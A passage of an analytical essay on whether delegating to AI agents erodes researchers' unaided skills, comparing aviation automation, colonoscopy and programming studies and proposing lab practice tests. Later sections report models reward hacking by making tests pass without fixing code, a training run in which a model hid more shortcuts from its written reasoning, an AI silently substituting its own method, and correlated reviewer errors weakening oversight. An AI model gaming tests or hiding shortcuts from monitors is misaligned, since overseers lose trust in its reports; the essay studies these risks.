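If the decline was real, it was probably not caused by lack of practice. In the later part of the study, the endoscopists still did 47% of their procedures without AI, so they were practising regularly, and three months is a short time for people with decades of experience to forget a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that AI made the endoscopists less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it, and mention an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI. Someone used to waiting for a marker on the screen may search less actively even when no marker will appear.

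The study rules out one of the three explanations for poor performance, that the skill was never acquired, because the endoscopists were experts whose results had been measured before the tool was introduced. It can't distinguish a decayed skill from an intact one used less fully. The study has no data on how long endoscopists took to withdraw the camera, which might have shown whether they were searching less carefully. A longer follow-up after switching the tool off for good would also help, since a lapse in attention should probably disappear faster than a loss of skill.

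Other evidence on colonoscopy is more favourable to AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal. So it isn't settled whether experts get worse, even for this one procedure.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

The second study is closer to machine-learning research, but it tested learning instead of retention. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial for Anthropic with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All had used Python regularly for at least a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once.

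The engineers had to complete two short coding tasks with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request, and the other half worked without AI. Afterwards everyone took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used. They knew about the quiz in advance.

The group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%. Shen and Tamkin report a standardised difference of 0.74, which means that the gap was 0.74 times the typical spread of scores. That puts the spread at about 23 percentage points, and with 26 people in each group the 95% confidence interval for the gap is

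$$17 \pm 2.01 \times 23 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{26} + \frac{1}{26}} \approx 17 \pm 13$$

or about 4 to 30 points. The trial is thus good evidence that the assistant reduced learning, but not of how much.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, probably because engineers without AI ran into more errors while they worked and had to solve them on their own. This fits Bainbridge's account of how operators learn. But the quiz covered only Trio, so the result doesn't mean the engineers with AI had become worse at debugging in general.

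The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that was not statistically significant, partly because some participants spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin went through recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI group by their style of working:

| Ways of using the assistant | Average quiz score |
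|---|---|
| Having it write all the code; starting alone and gradually handing over everything; relying on it to find and fix errors | Below 40% |
| Asking only conceptual questions; asking for explanations along with code; generating code and then asking questions to understand it | 65% or higher |

Engineers in the second row scored about as well as the group without AI. Those who asked only conceptual questions were also the second fastest, behind those who had the assistant write everything, so understanding the code didn't necessarily take much longer.

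This part of the result is much weaker than the main comparison because each style had only two to seven people and, more importantly, the engineers chose their own style. Engineers who are curious or already good at this sort of programming may ask more conceptual questions, and would also have done better on the quiz without AI. A trial that randomly assigned some engineers to delegate everything and others to ask only for explanations would show whether the style itself affects quiz scores.

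The trial isolates one of the three explanations, that the engineers with AI learned less, better than any of the pilot studies did. None of the engineers had known Trio before, so they could not have forgotten it, and they knew the quiz was coming. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that one group was better to begin with.

It's less clear how long the effect lasts. The quiz came right after a task that took well under an hour, and an engineer who uses a library for months would eventually run into its errors, with or without an assistant. On the other hand, the assistant only answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which do more of the work with less human involvement, to reduce learning further. This is a reasonable guess, but the trial didn't test it.

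A senior researcher who delegates to an agent is in the same position as these engineers whenever the agent uses a tool the researcher doesn't know. Researchers constantly encounter new libraries and kinds of hardware, so even experienced ones may never acquire some skills. The trial doesn't show whether they also lose skills they already had.

### What scientists and engineers say, and what their logs show

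Other recent data on scientists and engineers describe how they use AI or what they think of it, but don't include a test of skill.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

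This suggests that scientists pay more attention where their expertise matters most, which would help keep their skills in use. But a follow-up message is an imperfect sign of attention, because a scientist can check an answer carefully on paper without writing back, or ask for a revision without having understood the first version. The scientists had also signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues.

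In the same study's survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. This is an opinion about science as a whole, and someone whose own skills were fading could easily hold it.

OpenAI's November report included a survey of 101 people. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to frontier coding agents. The Rundown AI describes this as a trade for three months of access. The question was hypothetical, and the answer could mean that people can no longer work well without agents, or only that they find agents very useful.

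The people OpenAI interviewed also complained about "AI slop" and about the agents' research judgement. OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the interviewees credited those ideas to humans, but they said Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in coming up with ideas would last. This worry is about agents improving, and it would make sense even if the researcher's own ability never declined.

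Even asking directly about skill would be of limited use, because the pilots in Gillen's and Ebbatson's studies judged their own flying poorly. Researchers may judge their own skill better than pilots do, but these surveys provide no evidence of that.

### Experienced machine-learning researchers

None of these studies tracked the unaided skill of experienced machine-learning researchers over time. The colonoscopy study measured experts before and after they got AI, but in a visual search task. The programming trial measured coding, but only in a single session with a library that was new to everyone. The labs' own figures cover machine-learning researchers doing their own work, but they measure how often agents succeed and how much people use them rather than the researchers' unaided skill.

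Labs can't fill this gap just by timing researchers on the work they still do by hand. Suppose a researcher used to fix ten bugs a week, eight that took an hour each and two that took five hours each, for an average of 1.8 hours. If agents now fix the eight easy ones, the researcher's average rises to five hours without any loss of skill. A change like this would make a real decline in skill hard to detect.

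A fair measurement would test the same researchers on comparable tasks at different times with the agents switched off, and the first test would have to come before they began to delegate heavily. Many people at the leading labs already delegate heavily. If they did badly on such a test today, it would be as hard to tell whether they had lost the skill as it was with the crews in most of the accident reports.

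## Aviation findings that apply to researchers

Writers on AI and skill often draw on aviation because there is so little direct evidence about machine-learning researchers, but they reach quite different conclusions.

The BEA's evidence on the Air France 447 accident mostly suggests that the crew had never learned the skills they needed to recover after the autopilot disconnected at 35,000 feet. *The Skill Atrophy Trap*, Pan's essay for software engineers, says that the pilots' manual skills had faded without their noticing, and wrongly gives the altitude as 38,000 feet. Pan concludes that engineers should work on a problem alone for 15 to 30 minutes before asking an AI, and should regularly practise without one. That may be good advice, but the accident is poor support for it, because engineers in the crew's position would need to learn something new, not go back to work they used to do.

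*Skill Atrophy*, Osmani's short guide for developers, mentions pilots only as an illustration. Osmani thinks developers should keep using AI but maintain the skills that matter, because reviewing code takes even stronger skills than writing it. The guide cites no test of the claim about reviewing, and whether it holds probably depends on the error. Many people could spot a wrong sign in a formula they couldn't have derived, but someone who has never built a training pipeline could easily miss a subtle leak of test data into the training data.

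In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) make the most careful use of the comparison. They model how an organisation's ability to check automated work can decline, and they cite several of the pilot studies, but they add that evidence from aviation and medicine doesn't establish the same effect among people who review AI-produced research. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly calls aviation the best-established template for deskilling and describes causal evidence in software engineering as pending.

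A finding about pilots should apply to researchers only if its cause in the cockpit also exists in a lab. The five findings below meet this condition to different degrees.

### Recent practice and seniority

*Flying the Needles* found that recent practice was a better predictor of how well pilots flew by hand than total experience was. It could show this because long-haul pilots got far less practice at the same task than short-haul pilots with similar licences.

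Researchers probably vary at least as much as pilots in how much they practice, since some still debug by hand and others delegate nearly all of it. Debugging is also a cognitive skill, so recent practice may matter more, if anything. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which found that disuse erodes cognitive and accuracy-based skills faster than physical ones. Rules for pilots follow the same pattern. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* reports that the rules allow pilots who haven't flown for almost two years to fly by visual reference without passengers, but the limit for instrument flying, which is more cognitively demanding, is six months.

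Researchers who delegate debugging still read code and plan experiments, so they don't stop practising altogether. They also choose how much to delegate, whereas airline rosters largely determine how often a pilot lands. A link between practice and skill among researchers would therefore be weaker evidence that practice maintains skill than the same link among pilots.

The finding probably carries over to researchers (moderate confidence). Senior researchers who debugged for ten years may no longer do it well, but they may not need years to regain the skill. Although Pan cites a modelled estimate that recovering half of a skill lost to AI takes about 2.3 years, people in the retention experiments relearned faded skills quickly.

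### Losing track of the work

The 747 pilots who had to navigate without their computer made most of their mistakes by losing track of the route. On ordinary flights the computer followed the route for long stretches without their input, so the flight would still go well if they stopped keeping track.

This condition holds in a lab, probably more strongly. A pilot follows one aircraft along a planned route, while many OpenAI researchers run four or more agents at once, and nobody has planned each step those agents take. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. It cites a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are reasonable most of the time, as trusting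 the flight management computer was.

Researchers were also quick to hand over diagnosis. Anthropic surveyed its own engineers and researchers in 2025 and found that they used its model Claude most often to fix code errors and learn about the codebase. In the cockpit, the alerting system and the map display took over roughly the same work.

Gan and Gan distinguish an expert who hasn't followed the current situation from one whose competence has deteriorated. Researchers who don't follow an agent's work will almost certainly find it harder to take over that work. They could plausibly also get worse at debugging in general, but this is much less certain because the evidence that inattention erodes pilots' skills is a correlation among 16 people.

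One remedy that Mitchell and colleagues propose is for reviewers to write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This resembles the rough calculation that pilots use to check the computer's descent point. It gives reviewers some practice at diagnosis and makes them less easily swayed by the agent's answer.

### Misjudging one's own skill

Pilots can misjudge their manual flying skill for years, because an automated flight goes equally well whether or not they could have flown it by hand. Researchers have the same problem when an agent does the work, since a successful experiment is weak evidence of what they could have done alone.

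Writers who make this point about programmers usually cite a 2025 study by the evaluation group METR. It tested 16 experienced developers, who expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. Pan takes this as a sign that engineers don't notice their skills fading. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission that also uses Air France 447 as a warning, suggests that such misjudgements could let people become dependent on AI without noticing. Both claims go further than the result supports, because the developers misjudged how much the tools of early 2025 helped them, and people can make that mistake while still knowing how well they would work without the tools.

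Pilots in these studies misjudged their own skill in both directions. Gillen's pilots were confident but flew below the certification standard, whereas most of Ebbatson's pilots met their airline's standard even though they thought their skills had eroded. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that engineers worry about losing their skills. This worry is a good reason to test those skills, but it is not evidence that they have declined.

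This finding is a strong reason for labs not to rely on researchers' own opinions when deciding who needs practice. It's much harder to predict whether researchers would overestimate or underestimate their own skill.

### Drills that are too familiar

Pilots struggled with unfamiliar versions of emergencies they had practised because standard drills don't give them practice at recognising an emergency in its many forms, as one of the experimenters explains in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*.

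A lab that starts running drills could easily make them too predictable. Gan and Gan, like Mitchell and colleagues, propose planting known errors in work that people review, to see whether they catch them. Gan and Gan's examples include leakage between training and test data, an inappropriate statistical test and a wrong sign. They acknowledge that such tests measure only how well people detect the kinds of error that are planted. If a lab plants a data leak every quarter, its researchers will get good at finding data leaks, but not necessarily other errors.

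In an account published by Boston University, a biostatistician describes building a research pipeline with AI. The model failed to apply established methods correctly and instead invented its own approach after a web search, without mentioning it. The biostatistician found this only by reviewing the code by hand.

The finding therefore applies strongly to how labs design their tests. Labs should vary the planted errors, draw some from real failures and sometimes plant none. The effect of sudden alarm on a pilot with seconds to act is less relevant, because researchers can usually stop and think.

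### Practice that the workplace discourages

Some pilots told IATA that they left the autopilot on because their airline punished deviations. A mistake made while hand-flying could be recorded, and they faced no penalty for leaving the automation on.

There's no comparable evidence that AI labs punish people for working by hand. The more likely penalty is lost time, since a researcher who spends a day on a bug that an agent could fix in minutes will fall behind colleagues. Pan also describes an analysis that found managers with short time horizons pushed for more AI use than employees thinking about their long-term careers.

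Practice could disappear even without short-sighted managers. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation knows that skill fades and bears the full cost of every error it misses. An automated checker helps its staff but is sometimes unavailable. As the checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organisation has less reason to pay for it. Their simulation compares three checkers:

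| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% |

These figures depend on assumed costs and rates of forgetting. They also don't show that giving up practice is a mistake, because averaged over working and failed periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. The result can reverse if a tool makes expert judgement more valuable instead of replacing it.

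Unaided practice will very probably shrink in labs, as it did in airlines. An airline can encourage manual flying by promising not to punish small deviations, but a lab has to give researchers time to practice without AI agents.

### Newcomers

All five findings come from people who had already learned to do the work. Haslbeck and colleagues point out that flight schools train manual control intensively before they introduce automation, and Casner and colleagues warned that their results depend on this early mastery.

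Researchers aren't required to learn debugging before they use agents. The most reassuring finding from aviation, that well-learned hand-flying skills mostly survive years of little practice, therefore doesn't apply to a researcher who has delegated from the start. The pilot studies also can't show how such a researcher would perform, because airlines don't hire pilots who never learned to fly by hand.

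The biostatistician's account illustrates the difference. The writer had led the statistics on more than 30 cardiology studies and noticed wrong statistics and missing results in the pipeline's output. But they had no training in software engineering and could not meaningfully review that part of the code. Colleagues in computational biology couldn't either, so they all spot-checked the output. In this one person's case, practice without AI would keep up the statistical skill, but somebody would have to teach the software skill because it was never there.

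Newcomers have traditionally learned some of this by watching colleagues. An engineering leader at Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that she learns something every time she watches someone work. A company spokesperson said that pairing is increasingly about seeing how a colleague uses AI tools. That is worth learning, but newcomers who watch someone direct an agent see less of how that person would track down a fault alone.

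Pan argues that mid-career engineers are the most exposed, because they know enough to delegate a lot but haven't spent enough years seeing the consequences of their own decisions. This is plausible, and these engineers might have lost some skills and never acquired others. But Pan cites no test that compares career stages, and the participants in Shen and Tamkin's trial were mostly junior.

Teachers have begun to design courses to counter skill loss. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) proposes a physics course in which students use AI agents but also briefly study the inner workings of a method, look for planted errors and take weekly quizzes. The paper calls this design a bet, and notes that pilots' skills decayed despite far more training. That comparison may be too pessimistic, since the pilots' skills faded over years and the students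 would practise every week. But the pilots had mastered the skill first, and a brief exercise may not bring students to that level.

The safest lesson for a lab is to have newcomers debug by hand until they reach a set standard, and only then let them delegate most of their debugging. A standard is better than a fixed number of months because people learn at different speeds.

### A test of debugging with the agents off

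Suppose a lab wants to know whether heavy delegation is associated with worse debugging. It compares researchers who hand almost all their debugging to agents with researchers who still do most of it themselves. Everyone agrees to be tested at some point in the next three months, without knowing the day. Each researcher then gets a copy of a training codebase with a planted bug, and passes if they find the cause within an hour with agents switched off.

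The number of people needed depends on how different the groups are. Take the failure rates of the long-haul captains and short-haul first officers whom Haslbeck and colleagues tested, $p_1 = 7/27$ (26%) and $p_2 = 2/30$ (7%), and let $\bar{p}$ be their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the lab needs this many people in each group:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 57$$

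That is 114 researchers in total. With Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative with small counts, the lab would need about 67 per group. The pilot experiment had 57 people, so it had only about an even chance of detecting a difference of this size in failure rates. To detect a smaller difference, such as 26% versus 16%, the lab would need about 260 per group.

A finer measure would help, as it did with the pilots. The lab could record how many minutes each person takes to find the bug. If the gap were as large as in Shen and Tamkin's quiz, 0.74 standard deviations, about 30 people per group would be enough to detect it.

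For a test of reviewing, Gan and Gan recommend mixing faulty work with clean work, because otherwise someone who rejects everything gets a perfect score. They use a standard measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the clean cases scores 2.12. A reviewer who catches 95% but wrongly flags 40% scores 1.90, so this reviewer may be slightly worse at telling good work from bad despite catching more errors. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.25, so even a test of this size couldn't reliably rank the two reviewers.

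Even a large and clear gap between heavy delegators and the others would have several possible explanations:

- Researchers choose how much to delegate. Weak debuggers may delegate more because they need the help, or strong ones because they can check the results quickly.
- The groups may differ in seniority, in their type of research or in how well they know the codebase.
- People who haven't worked without agents for months may spend part of the hour getting used to it. If so, they should improve a lot after a few practice sessions.
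- Without earlier scores, the lab can't tell a skill that someone lost from one they never had.

Gan and Gan propose a stronger design, in which an organisation tests its teams before they get a new tool and then introduces the tool to them in random order. It's too late for that where researchers already delegate heavily, but a lab could still randomly assign half of them to regular unaided practice for six months, then test both groups. This would show whether practice helps, which the lab needs to know before it funds more, but not whether delegation had caused a loss.

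### A hand-flying policy for a lab

The FAA advises airlines to permit and encourage manual flying in easy conditions, and to let the captain decide when. A lab could adapt that advice, along with the rules on recent experience, roughly as follows:

| Part of the policy | Airline | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The captain, flight by flight | The researcher, task by task |
| Suitable conditions | Good weather, light traffic, rested crew | No close deadline, a change that is easy to undo |
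| Partial practice | Autopilot off, flight director on | The researcher writes the code, and an agent answers conceptual questions |
| Full practice | Raw-data flying | No AI |
| Minimum | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | A few complete debugging tasks each quarter |
| Check | Simulator session | An unannounced planted bug |
| After a long gap | Supervised takeoffs and landings | Tasks that a practised colleague reviews |

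The tasks should cover everything from the first symptom to a tested fix. A researcher who asks an agent where the bug is and then fixes it by hand gets little practice at diagnosis.

Without a required minimum amount of practice, researchers could put it off indefinitely. Nuclear power has a stricter minimum than aviation. According to Gan and Gan, a US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Gan and Gan suggest basing a minimum for reviewers on how many errors people need to be able to detect, instead of on hours. Nobody has measured how much practice people need to maintain their debugging skill, so a lab would have to guess at first and revise the figure as test results come in.

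The cost is easier to estimate. Half a day every two weeks is 5% of working time. The researcher still gets something done in those hours, but less than with agents. If agents make a person $s$ times as productive, the share of output lost is

$$5\% \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

At the 50% productivity gain that staff reported in Anthropic's survey, practice would reduce output by 1.7%. If agents made people five times as productive, the loss would be 4%. A lab with 100 researchers would thus lose the output of about two to four of them. The loss can't exceed 5% on this calculation, however good agents become, and it could be smaller if agents keep working on other tasks in the meantime. But researchers who keep stopping to check on the agents won't benefit much from the practice.

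The benefit of such a policy is unknown. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish colonoscopy study, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". A lab that adopts the policy should therefore start with a randomly chosen half of its staff, as in the trial described above.

A lab that tests researchers' unaided work also has to decide who sees the results. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring how well people oversee agents is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data in performance evaluations. If a missed bug could affect their pay, researchers would have the same reason as the pilots to avoid unaided work, so the scores should go only to them and to whoever plans their training.

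## Where the comparison with pilots fails

AI labs differ from cockpits in several ways. Some of these differences mean the evidence on pilots overstates the risk to researchers, and others mean it understates the risk.

### Time to think

A pilot may have only seconds to respond when the automation fails. On Air France 447, the long stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. A researcher who suspects a mistake can usually stop the run, read the code and ask a colleague. Someone who has forgotten how a tool works can look it up, and someone out of practice at debugging who needs three hours instead of one will normally still find the bug. In this respect, the pilot studies, especially the experiments on surprise, overestimate the danger of lost skill for researchers.

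However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents may silently delete files or make private data public, and stopping the agent afterwards doesn't undo either.

A bigger problem is that agents produce work faster than people can review it properly. At OpenAI's average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per researcher per day, a researcher who spent eight hours only reviewing would have about 84 minutes for each eight hours of agent work. The heaviest users would have far less. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, while OpenAI put the median at $2,400. Researchers therefore have plenty of time to examine any one suspicious result but not every result, so they have to work out which ones are suspicious.

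The comparison with pilots also understates how long research errors can last. A crew usually learns within hours whether a flight went well, but a bug in shared code can affect many experiments before anyone notices it. If each experiment that uses the code has a 10% chance of exposing the bug, an average of nine will finish before the one that exposes it.

### Handover without an alarm

An alarm sounds when an autopilot disconnects, so the crew knows that they have to fly. A researcher may get no such signal to take over when an agent makes a mistake, because the result can still look finished.

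Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes shows a plan to take a shortcut, such as making a test pass without fixing the program. But a model can also take a shortcut that doesn't appear in its written reasoning, so reading the reasoning is not a reliable way to catch shortcuts.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. Over the run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the model continued to cheat. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

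Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled:

$$1.26 \times \frac{36.4\%}{11.2\%} \approx 4.1$$

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty was probably the cause.

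This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, and a training mistake caused the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often the agents that researchers use today hide shortcuts. Reading the reasoning is useful, because the model mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts even at the end of the run. But it left out about one in nine at the start, so a researcher can't take reasoning that mentions no shortcut as proof that the agent took none.

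Finished papers are even less informative. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examined two open-source systems that carry out research automatically and, according to *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026), identified four kinds of failure: choosing favourable benchmarks, letting training data overlap with test data, misusing metrics, and selecting the best results afterwards. All four are easy to overlook in the final paper. Language models acting as auditors detected each of them significantly more accurately when they had the logs and code as well as the paper. An auditor with the logs can, for example, compare the reported results with all the results the system obtained.

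Aircraft systems can also go wrong without an alarm, as on Asiana 214 and in the 747 experiment with disabled alerts. These cases resemble an agent's unnoticed mistake much more closely than the Air France accident does.

Most of the evidence on pilots, however, concerns how well they fly once they know they have to take over. Researchers who delegate engineering to AI agents may never find out that they should have taken over, so this evidence understates their risk.

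### A job with moving limits

An autopilot does a fixed job within limits that its designers know and the crew can learn from a manual. A common model in automation research divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An autopilot mainly does the last, whereas agents also diagnose problems. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) points out that agents automate all four stages to a high degree at once, and that the model predicts the heaviest burden on the supervisor in this case. The prediction is based on older kinds of automation, and nobody seems to have tested it on people who supervise coding agents.

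If the alerting system doesn't show why an autopilot disconnected, pilots have to work it out themselves. A researcher whose agent fails can ask that agent, or another one, what went wrong. Researchers may therefore get even less practice at diagnosis than pilots do, so the aviation evidence may understate how much of that skill they lose.

It's also harder to learn when to distrust an agent than when to distrust an autopilot. Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures in advance, because developers build agents to be flexible. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that current models' abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

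A researcher's experience of agents goes out of date quickly. According to EconoTimes, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled between March and October 2026. Someone who stopped delegating such tasks in March would by autumn be doing a lot of work an agent could have done. Someone who had mostly seen agents monitor training runs, which they do well, might trust them too much with serving code, where they still perform poorly.

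The comparison with pilots is too pessimistic in that researchers should have to step in on a smaller share of tasks as agents improve. But the total number of failures can still rise if people delegate more. A lab that delegates 100 tasks with a 65% failure rate has 65 failures. If the failure rate falls to 20% but the lab delegates 500 tasks, it has 100 failures.

### Whether the skill will still be needed

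Hand-flying has changed little in decades. A pilot who learned to fly an ILS approach on raw data in 1990 could use the same skill today. Research engineers change their libraries, hardware and tools every few years, so regular practice could preserve a skill they no longer need.

The argument from obsolescence takes this further and holds that researchers shouldn't try to preserve their unaided engineering skill at all. Pilots have to be able to fly by hand because, when the autopilot fails in the air, there is nobody else to take over. A researcher whose agent fails can try a different agent, or wait a few months for a better one. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that OpenAI's agents did not complete unaided fell from 77% in March to 54% in October. If it continued to shrink by the same proportion every seven months, then by December 2027 it would be

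$$54\% \times \left(\frac{54}{77}\right)^2 \approx 27\%$$

A skill that takes years to fade might then disappear no faster than the need for it.

Programmers have given up skills before without obvious harm. Few machine-learning researchers can write machine code or work out the gradients of a large network by hand, since compilers and automatic differentiation do this for them. Hardly anyone thinks research has suffered, and most people would say it has improved, because researchers can spend their time on other things.

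AI is now causing the same shift in software engineering. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (2026) lists routine coding, manual testing and search among the activities AI is making obsolete, and stresses that engineering always involved more than writing code. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) cites a study in which 82% of professional developers spent less time writing code, as their work shifted towards checking it. If a researcher's job is to direct agents and check their work, an afternoon of debugging by hand takes time away from learning that job. Practice could even do harm, because once agents debug better than a well-practised person, a researcher who insists on taking over will make the result worse.

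This argument is probably right about many skills specific to one tool. A researcher loses very little by forgetting the commands of a library that the field is about to abandon.

The main reply is that a researcher may need to have done the work to judge its results. People can use a compiler without understanding its output because its designers know exactly what correct output is and have tested the compiler thoroughly. A researcher who asks an agent to find out whether a training method works usually has no such definition of a correct answer. Somebody has to judge whether the experiment was a fair test, and that person may need to know from experience how such experiments go wrong.

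The remaining errors may also become harder to spot, because as agents get better at catching obvious bugs, more of the bugs that reach the researcher will be ones the agents could not find. Reviewers would then need more skill than before, much as Bainbridge argued about operators.

Some indirect evidence supports the reply. Mitchell and colleagues cite research indicating that people need solid knowledge of a field to take over when automation fails, and that experts rely too much on AI in areas slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced developer works in a new programming language. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises a 2025 economic model by Ide and Talamàs, which predicts that autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable workers, whereas AI that only assists mainly benefits the least knowledgeable. If so, knowledge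 becomes more valuable as people delegate more.

None of this shows that the knowledge has to come from doing the work by hand. A researcher might learn to recognize a data leak faster by reviewing 50 of them than by causing a few. A lab could test this by randomly assigning half of a group of newcomers to build training pipelines by hand and the other half to review pipelines that agents had built, for the same number of hours. Both groups would then look for planted errors in a kind of work neither had seen. If the reviewers did as well as the builders, the obsolescence argument would be much stronger. If they did clearly worse, labs would have a good reason to keep some work for people even when agents do it better.

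The two sides also disagree, often without saying so, about how long agents will be able to do most of the work but still need people to check it. Labs are in that period now. If it lasts two years, most experienced researchers can probably get through it on what they already know, but if it lasts twenty, today's newcomers will do most of the checking, and how they learned will matter a lot.

The comparison with pilots could therefore either overstate or understate the risk to researchers. It overstates the risk if unaided skill is becoming obsolete, because losing it would then do little harm. But judgement may depend on recent hands-on work, in which case the comparison understates the risk, because pilots could draw for decades on skills they had learned once, while researchers would have to keep learning new ones.

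### Licences, standards and simulators

Pilots have licences, agreed standards, certified simulators and a legal duty to take over from the automation. Researchers have none of these, and much of what we know about pilots' skills depends on them.

Licensing rules require pilots to demonstrate certain skills at regular intervals, whether or not they think they need practice. The rules set a limit of one dot, so Haslbeck and colleagues could count how many pilots failed. There is no accepted figure for how quickly a competent researcher should find a bug, or for what share of errors a reviewer should catch. Simulators let experimenters give dozens of pilots the same failure in the same aircraft, but a debugging test built on one lab's codebase might be meaningless at another.

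Pilots and researchers also differ in their duty to take over. The pilot flying remains responsible for the aircraft's path while the autopilot is on. Researchers are responsible for their published results, but someone who accepts an agent's code without reading it usually breaks no rule. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including the ability to intervene, but a coding agent inside a research lab would not normally count as high-risk. Mitchell and colleagues add that such frameworks contain little about whether the people in charge can realistically do what the rules expect.

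Researchers also get little preparation for supervising AI agents. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* argues that engineering courses have largely ignored research on supervising automation because their graduates used to build things themselves.

The comparison with pilots is too reassuring. Airlines and regulators found signs of declining skill partly because pilots were already taking tests. A lab without tests could go much longer before anyone noticed that its researchers' skills were declining.

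One advantage of the lack of rules is that labs can act quickly. US airlines had more than five years to comply with the FAA's 2013 training rule, while a lab could start testing its researchers next month. Lighter rules are also reasonable when mistakes are less dangerous, and most research bugs don't put anyone's life at risk, though bugs in the safety tests of powerful models may.

### Second opinions with the same blind spots

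An airliner's two pilots share the same displays and have the same few seconds to react. A researcher can have several colleagues or models review the same work separately and without hurry. The risk to researchers should therefore be lower than pilots' failures suggest, provided that the reviewers don't all miss the same errors.

Suppose that two reviewers each miss a share $m$ of errors and that the correlation between their misses is $\varphi$. The share that both miss is

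$$m^2 + \varphi\, m(1-m)$$

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 9% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 19.5%, and if they always miss the same errors, the second review adds nothing.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model reviewing code from its own model family is close to the worst case, because the two share an architecture and training data. It also argues that a reviewer with no separate specification can only check the code against itself. For example, an agent may misunderstand a request and measure accuracy on the wrong dataset. The code does what it appears to do, so a second model that sees only the code has no evidence of the mistake.

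Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

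These results may overstate the problem for code review. Some wrong answers on a multiple-choice test are more tempting than others, so people would probably also choose the same ones more often than chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But the human figures come from earlier research, and the questions may not have been comparable. When something unpredictable happens, all forecasters are wrong in the same direction, so part of a high correlation can come from the choice of questions.

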